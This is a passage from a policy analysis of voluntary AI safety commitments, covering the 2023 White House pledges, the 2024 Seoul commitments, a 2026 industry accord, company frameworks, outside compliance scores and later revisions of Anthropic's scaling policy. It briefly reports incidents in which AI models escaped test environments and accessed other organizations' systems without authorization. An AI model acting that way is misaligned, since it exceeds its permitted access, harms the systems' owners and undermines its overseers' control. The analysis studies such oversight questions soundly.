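When Congress won't act, states can still give companies something to lose by refusing a strict code. In September, for example, Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Federal attempts to override state AI laws therefore affect the bargain. An override that imposed no new duties would reduce the combined threat from federal and state law and restore the default Kaminski described, in which a company loses almost nothing by refusing.

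The same attempts can make some kind of federal law more likely, because companies may want one. Suppose state laws cost a developer $300 million and a federal law that replaced them would cost $100 million. The developer would gain $200 million from the federal law, so L is negative and the law is not a threat. In privacy, groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce were similarly urging Congress by November 2018 to pass a federal law that overrode state laws, according to the National Law Review.

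The effect of an override therefore depends on what Congress attaches to it. The Senate draft in September combined an override with the duty of care and the power to block models, so companies would have gained relief from state laws only by accepting strict federal ones. This combination makes a strict law more likely than it would be without an override, because the override offers Cruz and the industry something they want.

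The House draft from June would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would weaken the threat from the states for that period, but companies would know that the states could act again afterwards.

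## What the AI commitments say and who wrote them

The 2026 accord mostly calls for supervision that large companies can afford, as bargaining theory predicts. The 2024 Seoul commitments look like an exception because companies promised to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risks low enough.

### The three joint texts

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
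|---|---|---|---|
| First signers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 16 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
| Who produced the text | The Biden White House and the companies | The British and South Korean governments announced it with the companies' agreement | Company leaders, with Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafting |
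| Main duties | Test new models, protect them from theft, share safety information, help users recognize AI-made images and sound | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and halt if safeguards can't keep risks below them | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | The next summit, in February 2025 | None |
| Outside check | Outside experts take part in testing | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses |
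| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2023 text contained eight commitments. Some were fairly concrete, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Others, such as developing AI to help with society's greatest challenges, set no standard that a company could fail to meet. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so the companies could sign without changing the products they were already selling. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

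The text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) went further, in that each company had to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, how it would keep its models below that level, and who inside the company was responsible. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that some press coverage called this a "kill switch." It also cites Ars Technica's point that nobody had explained how the companies would be held to account. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said it was too early to consider a law.

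Companies therefore made a promise that sounds demanding even though they faced no serious legal threat, probably because each company sets its own thresholds. A promise to halt barely restricts a company that also decides what would trigger the halt, since it can set the trigger far above anything its models can do. The privacy advocates' narrow rule on face recognition left companies no such choice, because it specified the forbidden conduct.

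### The accord's four layers

The "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, pointed out. It is the president's preferred name for the technology. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced most of the wording, which asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers:

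1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
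4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected the clause about breaking into systems with recent incidents at three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

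The signers also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. They said it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but did not say when or support any particular bill. In 2023, by contrast, the companies had treated their commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived.

Much of the accord reads like advice to an industry, as the drone practices do. But near the end, the signers state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this," whether or not a law requires it. Because each company is making a promise about its own conduct, the accord is closer to an adopted code of conduct than the list of layers suggests. To enforce it, a regulator would still have to work out what counts as breaking it.

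The accord is stricter than the Seoul text about supervision. At Seoul, companies had to consider outside evaluations only where appropriate, but the accord attaches no such qualifier to its external auditor. It also defines a role for the board. But it contains no threshold and no promise to halt. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's controls work perfectly and have shown that a model is very good at designing pathogens. The accord requires the company to fix "issues," but none of its four layers requires the company to keep the model off the market.

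Five of the six signers (all but Nvidia) were also among the original signers at Seoul, and the accord does not cancel what they promised there. The two texts could work together if the accord's auditors checked whether each of these companies respects its own thresholds, but the accord doesn't require this. It requires auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended," meaning as the company intended.

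### Who counts as an independent auditor

The third layer is the accord's main advance on the privacy codes, none of which required anyone outside the company to check compliance. It is also the layer the drafters defined least. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that the accord does not say who is qualified to assess compliance, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favor accredited assessors, but these omissions are plain from the accord's wording.

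Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to review its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report. If the same firm helped to design those controls, it is reviewing its own work. If the largest risks fell outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Either way, the developer could say it had done what the accord asks.

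TRUSTe had little reason to be strict with the websites that paid for its seal. An AI auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a similar reason to be lenient. AI companies are better known than most of those websites were, so a failure would probably hurt the auditor more than it would have hurt TRUSTe, but that is a weak safeguard if the audit report stays private. Under the accord, reports go to a board committee, and there is no provision for publishing them.

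The signers could draw on existing work for a definition. Desai recommends that assessors meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before work begins, publish their methods, and have their own work independently reviewed. Accountants already follow similar rules when they audit financial statements. Desai also warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers. BBBOnLine faced a similar trade-off with its stricter seal.

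Other parts of the accord are just as vague. It does not define a "frontier" model or "robust" controls. It also sets no interval between audits, so a company that commissioned one in 2027 and the next in 2031 would not clearly have violated the accord.

### How a company's own framework works

Frontier safety frameworks are much more specific than the accord because each company writes its own, for its own models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out a five-part process.

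1. **Capability threshold.** OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices, meaning people with basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
2. **Test.** Staff run automated tests on new models. When these suggest that a model may be near a threshold, they can follow up with slower work, such as trials with human participants or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
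3. **Safeguard.** A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. They might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and protecting the model from theft. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. **Decision maker.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the result.
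5. **Right to amend.** OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and can change it. It can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's framework doesn't give a number for how much help a model must provide to count as High, so people have to decide. Suppose OpenAI asks two groups of volunteers with some biology training to plan the production of a known pathogen, one using the new model and the other only older tools. The volunteers with the new model make 20 percent fewer serious errors. If the advisory group and the chief executive think that is meaningful help, the model is High and OpenAI must have its safeguards ready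 before release. Otherwise, it can release the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI has good reasons to leave room for judgment. A fixed score could become useless within months, as models learn to pass the test for reasons that have little to do with danger. Company staff also know their models better than anyone else. The app code's confusing categories show the risk of fixing definitions before testing them.

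The clause on competitors is more troubling, even though it addresses a real problem. If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make weapons, OpenAI may reduce the danger very little by holding back its own. But it would also lose customers by holding back, so a rival's release gives it a commercial reason to break its promise. The framework therefore binds OpenAI least when competition is strongest, unless its leaders, who decide whether the three conditions hold, apply them strictly.

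OpenAI wrote the rule, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. It can also rewrite the rule. A company that adopted the app code could withdraw from it but could not edit it and still claim to follow the original. Several AI companies have since revised their frameworks. Some laws now require developers to have a framework, which limits what a company can quietly drop.

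### Whether an outsider could spot a broken promise

When outsiders can't check whether a company keeps a promise, they have to rely on the company's honesty or on an employee who speaks up. One duty from each kind of text shows how much the texts differ in whether outsiders can check compliance.

| Text | Duty | Could an outsider tell that a company had broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| App code | Tell users if the app shares their precise location with ad networks | Often |
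| Drone best practices | Make a reasonable effort, where practicable, to tell people in advance that a drone may collect data about them | Rarely |
| OpenAI's framework | Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with High capability | In part |
| 2026 accord | Have an independent outsider assess the company's controls | Rarely |

A researcher could check the code of the weather app Drizzle the way others have checked app store labels. This would miss any locations that Drizzle later passed on from its own servers, but it would catch a lot.

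A neighbor who gets no notice before a drone flies overhead can't tell whether notice was practicable or what effort the operator made to give it, so the missing notice proves little.

OpenAI's duty falls in between. Everyone can see when OpenAI releases a model, and outside testers can try to get dangerous help from it. If they succeed, they have shown that the safeguards are imperfect, but not that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company promised only to reduce the risk sufficiently. Outsiders also can't test a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

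A company that doesn't name its auditor does not breach the accord, since the signers did not promise to name one. If a company does name its auditor, outsiders can look into the auditor's business ties but probably not into what it examined. While defending self-policing, President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to get into such complex models, according to Duball. That difficulty would also apply to the accord's external auditors, which is a reason to expect them to have little access.

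Two other parts of the accord are easier to check. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded and publish information about their board committees, so investors can see whether they have given a committee the job. If a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may notice. Such a break-in would be good evidence that the company's controls fell short of the accord, although the company could reply that it had promised robust controls, not perfect ones.

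### Who took part in writing the texts

The NTIA's open meetings left an incomplete public record of what companies asked for and what later drafts dropped. For the AI commitments, the public has the finished texts but almost no information about how they were developed.

In 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders to discuss AI shortly before the White House announced the companies' commitments. Those leaders did not sign the text or negotiate it in public, and Griffin's complaint that civil society had almost no part in shaping it is fair. The Seoul text at least called for companies to explain how outsiders, including civil society and the public, are involved in assessing risks, "if at all," so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders are not involved.

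The accord came together quickly. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at that dinner, held for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Both accounts could be true if he wrote a first version and the others edited it. In either case, the text was written by the people whose conduct it was supposed to govern.

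The public could not yet read the agreement when Trump announced it. When Scribner and colleagues asked for details, the White House told them to turn on notifications from the president's social media account, where he later posted the document.

Without drafts, outsiders can't tell what the signers considered and rejected. The accord says nothing about the pace of development, although several of the executives at the meeting had called for slowing down frontier models, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the summit as a response to such suggestions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, may have asked for a clause on pace and been refused, or he may never have raised it because a joint promise to slow down might have caused trouble under antitrust law. Consumer groups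 were present at the face recognition talks and could report what industry had refused, but nobody in that role has described the drafting of the accord.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan, although both had signed in 2023 and at Seoul. The accord went ahead without two of the world's largest technology companies, and the White House still presented it as an industry commitment. This weakens the argument that free riding should be rare among famous AI companies.

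The government has also kept its own rules private. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which the government would review frontier models. On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that week that the finished rulebook was still not public and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about it. They had clear reason to be, since their largest competitors had attended the meeting.

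Some secrecy is defensible, because a public description of how officials test a model for help with biological weapons could show an attacker what the tests miss. That risk is a reason to withhold the details of the tests, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules on who must submit a model, when, and what happens if it fails. Unless those rules are public, voters and customers can't tell whether a company has followed them.

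Openness has limits too, since the NTIA's open meetings did not get consumer groups even a narrow rule on face recognition. But if consumer groups had helped to write the accord, they would probably have asked what makes an auditor independent. Even without an answer, the public would know that the companies had been asked and had declined.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

The signers presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing they would ever do, and Amodei said ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. The Cato Institute's Londono welcomed it on similar grounds. An imperfect text that six major companies sign in a week can be worth more than a better one they never finish, and the Do Not Track talks show how long an open process can go on without agreement.

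The design also has merits. The four layers let separate groups of people notice a problem, and some of them don't report to the managers who want to release the model. The accord will have made a difference if it leads any of the six companies to appoint an external auditor or create a board committee for AI safety that it didn't have before September 2026. Congress could also copy the layers into a statute later. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, similarly counted existing voluntary commitments among the building blocks of a federal system. But it also said that choices about frontier AI should be made "through democratic processes," and a text that executives drafted among themselves hardly meets that standard.

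Trump offered a different defense, saying that the companies were "at stake" if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other." A disaster could indeed ruin the company responsible, but much of the damage would fall on other people, so the company's own losses don't give it enough reason to be careful. It is also doubtful that the companies would police each other effectively. Google can test a released OpenAI model like any other outsider, but it can't see OpenAI's internal controls, and the accord gives it no right to. A company that publicly accused a rival might also invite the same scrutiny of its own models.

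David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Critics object mainly that the companies accept this responsibility without legal liability. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. He overstates this if the accord leads even one company to catch a serious failure, but the accord does leave the race unchanged.

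The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* made a related case against company frameworks in 2024, arguing that companies can violate them without serious repercussions and that the profit motive weakens good intentions. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members who had concluded that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. Toner and McCauley were on the board that removed OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and both of them then left the board. This bears directly on the accord's fourth layer, since a board committee can have full formal authority and still lose a dispute with the managers it oversees.

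The signers can answer part of this criticism without waiting for Congress, because they have agreed to meet regularly and write standards. They could define what counts as an independent auditor, bar a firm from assessing controls it helped design, and promise to publish a summary of each audit. None of this would cost much compared with training a frontier model, so cost would be a poor reason not to do it.

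## Scores of how far AI companies kept their commitments

Outside researchers have given AI companies compliance scores, which grade how far they kept their promises, and have also rated the quality of the promises and of the companies' safety work in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had done about the 2023 White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the text of companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research nonprofit. The newest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices whether or not a company promised them.

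| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Rubric | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators, from which seven experts assigned letter grades |
| Evidence allowed | Companies' own publications up to December 31, 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public sources and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 |
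| Middle score | 50% (mean 53%) | 18% | D− |
| Range | 13% to 83% | 8% to 34% | F to C+ |

The percentages are not comparable across columns. A company could do everything it promised in its framework and still get 18 percent from Stelling and colleagues because it promised so little.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 questions, each tied to a passage in the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company earned a point for each action the researchers could confirm from documents it had published. News reports and leaks did not count.

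Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so 75.6 percent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The mean score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Apple signed alone in July 2024, so it had only five months to publish anything before the cutoff.

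Signing two months earlier can't explain a 24-point gap when both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects differences between the companies before they signed rather than an effect of signing.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound | 92% |
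| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share safety information | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The best and worst results both need correcting. Half the companies received full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest score for any commitment.

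Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting them as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, which received full marks in the detailed scores on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Without those marks, the average falls to 17 percent. On either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence of compliance.

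### How an average can hide an unmet promise

The 53 percent average for sharing safety information combines very different results on four questions, so it would be misleading to say that companies half kept that promise.

| Question | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum for developing safety standards? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
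| Does its forum circulate information about risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies earned the first point by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Six of them, including Apple and Nvidia, earned no other point for information sharing. Without that question, the average falls to 38 percent.

Sharing information with the government is arguably the part of the commitment the public most needs, since officials can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by agreeing to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The average gives joining a consortium the same weight as letting the government test a model.

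### How many Seoul signers published a framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signers had missed at least one part of the commitment by then, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Some of those companies may still have published a framework.

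Four more companies joined the original 16. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 (60 percent) had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It also lists IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two would raise the total to 14.

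At least two of the missing frameworks were still missing in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish full ones. These companies have the clearest failures in any of the scores, because they had promised to publish something by a set date and anyone could check whether they had.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues rated the 12 published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked at how each company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk and assigns responsibility. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider."

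Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

They acknowledged that nuclear-style risk management is an aspirational standard for such a young industry. Companies would find it harder to dismiss their other benchmark, a hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion from its competitors. It would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. Each of those commitments had already been published by at least one AI company, so they can't all be impractical.

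The ratings cover what a framework contains, not whether it would work, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions.

### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies. The experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

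Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), read the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The experts did criticize the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause. But the overall grades are a poor measure of that erosion, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades despite weakening their promises. The index covers so much else, including privacy and military work, that a company can break a promise without changing its overall grade.

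Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One covers whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could do neither without breaking a promise.

The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and those that did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and scored 0.87 and 0.47 on a scale where a C is 2.0. Three signers had similar scores: Z.ai with 0.88, xAI with 0.65 and Mistral with 0.33. The four highest-scoring companies had all signed, but they differ from the rest in many other ways, including money and public attention. Signing did not guarantee better practice. The comparison cannot show whether signing helped, because there are only two non-signers, and both are Chinese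 companies subject to different laws from most signers.

For the six signers of the 2026 accord, the three sets of scores give a broadly similar order.

| Company | White House commitments | Framework quality | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

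The agreement might mean that the researchers had identified the most careful companies, or that they had all rewarded the companies that publish the most.

### Public evidence measures disclosure

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights perfectly could still have scored zero if it said nothing about its security for fear of helping thieves. The researchers also noted that companies sometimes bury documents deep in their websites or take them down.

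The scores could be too high or too low. If every document used for scoring was accurate, true compliance could lie anywhere from the score to 100 percent. But companies don't always describe themselves accurately. Researchers who ran apps to see what data the apps sent found that many privacy labels were false or incomplete.

The other two sets of scores have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they might underrate a company that had strong practices but a framework with little detail, or overrate one that wrote a detailed framework and ignored it. They pointed out that xAI had released Grok 4 without the evaluation report its framework called for. The Future of Life Institute said it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and that it could not assess how well the companies protected their model weights.

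The institute's survey gets more information from companies, but it doesn't solve this problem. Only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. In November 2025, the institute's evidence sheet on the AI Seoul Summit commitments described some frameworks as "substantially implemented" based on the companies' own answers.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put pressure on companies' reputations, which rewards them for disclosing more. But a company's lawyers may want it to disclose less, because a regulator might enforce any specific commitment. Lawyers gave app companies a similar warning about pledging to follow the NTIA's code. A company that disclosed less on this advice could see its score fall even if its practices stayed the same.

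Wang and colleagues recommended that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they had done about each part of it. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments with its actions, although such a page gives only the company's side. The 2026 accord doesn't require any public report, so anyone scoring companies' compliance with it would have even less information.

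### Where companies disagree with the scores

Several companies had published their own accounts of how they met the White House commitments, and some of these conflict with the scores. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Meta has a reasonable case, because the commitment refers to sharing "among companies and governments" and does not say that the information must be private. Meta earned the other three points for information sharing, and one more point would have raised its overall score only from 67 to 70 percent.

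Salesforce claimed credit for a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws. The researchers gave it no point because Salesforce had not said that the program covered its own AI systems. Their argument is stronger because the commitment was to include AI systems in such programs.

Other disagreements are about whether a criterion suits a company. In an earlier exercise based on British government criteria, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies* gave Meta 48 percent. Meta lost points for security, including the protection of model weights, and the center linked this to Meta's strong support for open models. A developer that releases its weights has no reason to secure them. Whether it should release them is a real safety question, but we can't answer it from a low security score.

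Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves, all of which Stelling and colleagues expected companies to cover. Cohere argues that research on the likelihood of these risks is immature. The researchers gave it 10 percent or less for justifying its exclusions, even though it had given this reason. If the reason is persuasive, Cohere's score of 8 percent is too harsh.

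Companies could also fairly object that the White House never said how much action would be enough to meet a commitment. Wang and colleagues largely agreed, and questioned whether commitments as broad as "protecting children" mean much. They gave Meta the point for that commitment because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Vague commitments can therefore make scores too generous as well as too harsh.

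### Whether companies keep cheap promises more often

If companies mainly keep the promises that burden them least, a good average score is weak evidence that they keep the more burdensome ones. Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They did not estimate how burdensome each promise was, so the estimates below are rough judgments.

| Promise | Companies that earned the point | Likely cost | Easy for outsiders to see? |
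|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do | 16 of 16 | Low, since it doubles as advertising | Yes |
| List inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Low | Yes |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Low | Yes |
| Limit access to model weights to staff who need it | 3 of 15 | Fairly low | No |
| Red-team models for every listed kind of risk | 2 of 16 | High | Partly |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 15 | High | No |

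The two rows with 15 companies leave out Palantir and its automatic points.

The promises that scored well and take little work are also easy for outsiders to see, while the demanding ones that scored badly are mostly hidden. The low scores could therefore mean that companies avoid demanding work or that they do it without publishing the details. Limiting access to weights is a standard precaution that takes fairly little work, yet only three companies had public evidence of it. Marking AI-made images takes real engineering, yet the eight companies it applied to scored 84 percent. In both cases, the visibility of the work predicts the score better than the effort required. But six of the eight companies helped to run the body that sets the standard for such markings, so they may have had their own reasons to adopt it.

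Helping citizens understand AI is an odd exception, because it is cheap and visible, yet no company earned the point. Strict scoring partly explains this. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers gave OpenAI no credit because the fund's description covered what AI can do and left out its nature, limits and impact.

A proper test would need cost estimates made before anyone saw the scores, inspections inside the companies, and a record of what the companies were doing before they signed. Even then, it would mostly cover periods when the commitments were easy to keep.

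### Nobody appears to have scored the privacy codes

There seems to be no comparable audit of the NTIA's privacy texts. The closest is the agency's 2014 statement on the app code, which covers adoption rather than compliance.

The AI companies' average of 53 percent and the app code's handful of known adopters measure different things, so they don't show that AI companies have done better. Every company in Wang and colleagues' sample had signed the commitments, while most app companies never adopted the code and so had no promise to keep. The few that adopted it may have followed it perfectly.

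The app privacy code would have been much easier to audit than the AI companies' commitments, because a researcher could have compared an app's notice with the data the app sent. No such test exists for whether an AI company has empowered its safety team. Someone with old copies of the apps and their notices might still be able to do the audit, but the code had very few adopters.

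## What companies did when a commitment became costly

When a safety promise threatened to become expensive, AI companies more often rewrote it than openly broke it. Their frameworks allow such revisions. A company that publicly rewrites a promise deceives nobody, but if it drops the promise because keeping it would hurt the business, the promise still fails the cost test, so revisions matter as much as breaches.

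### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or similar weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

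In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, was below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that in internal tests, the model advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a precaution. They included classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

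Anthropic therefore kept its promise even though it had a launch to protect and could have used an honest doubt as an excuse to break it. The case passes the cost test, though the burden was moderate. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and Anthropic (2026) later described the costs of the safeguards as reasonable.

It is harder to say whether the promise made a difference. Anthropic says it did, because making safeguards a condition of launch pushed staff to build them faster. This is plausible, but some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have built its own without the promise.

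Anthropic also changed two of its requirements before the launch. In 2023, it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the "warning sign" tests that would show a model was getting close. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4 but not those tests. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

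The other change came on May 14, about a week before the launch. ASL-3 security had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that a would-be weapon maker was more likely to trick a released model into helping than to steal one, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic adjusting the standard to what it could meet by launch day. The public documents don't show which explanation is right.

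Anthropic had handled smaller lapses similarly. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. We know about the delay only because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which makes its lapses easier to detect than those of a company without a log.

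### Anthropic's promise to pause

The same policy contained a much more expensive promise.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever it can't keep up with the safety procedures they require |
| May 2025 (2.2) | If a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready, pause training of models at least as capable |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its safety measures fall short when all close competitors have strong ones |
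| July 2026 (3.4) | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

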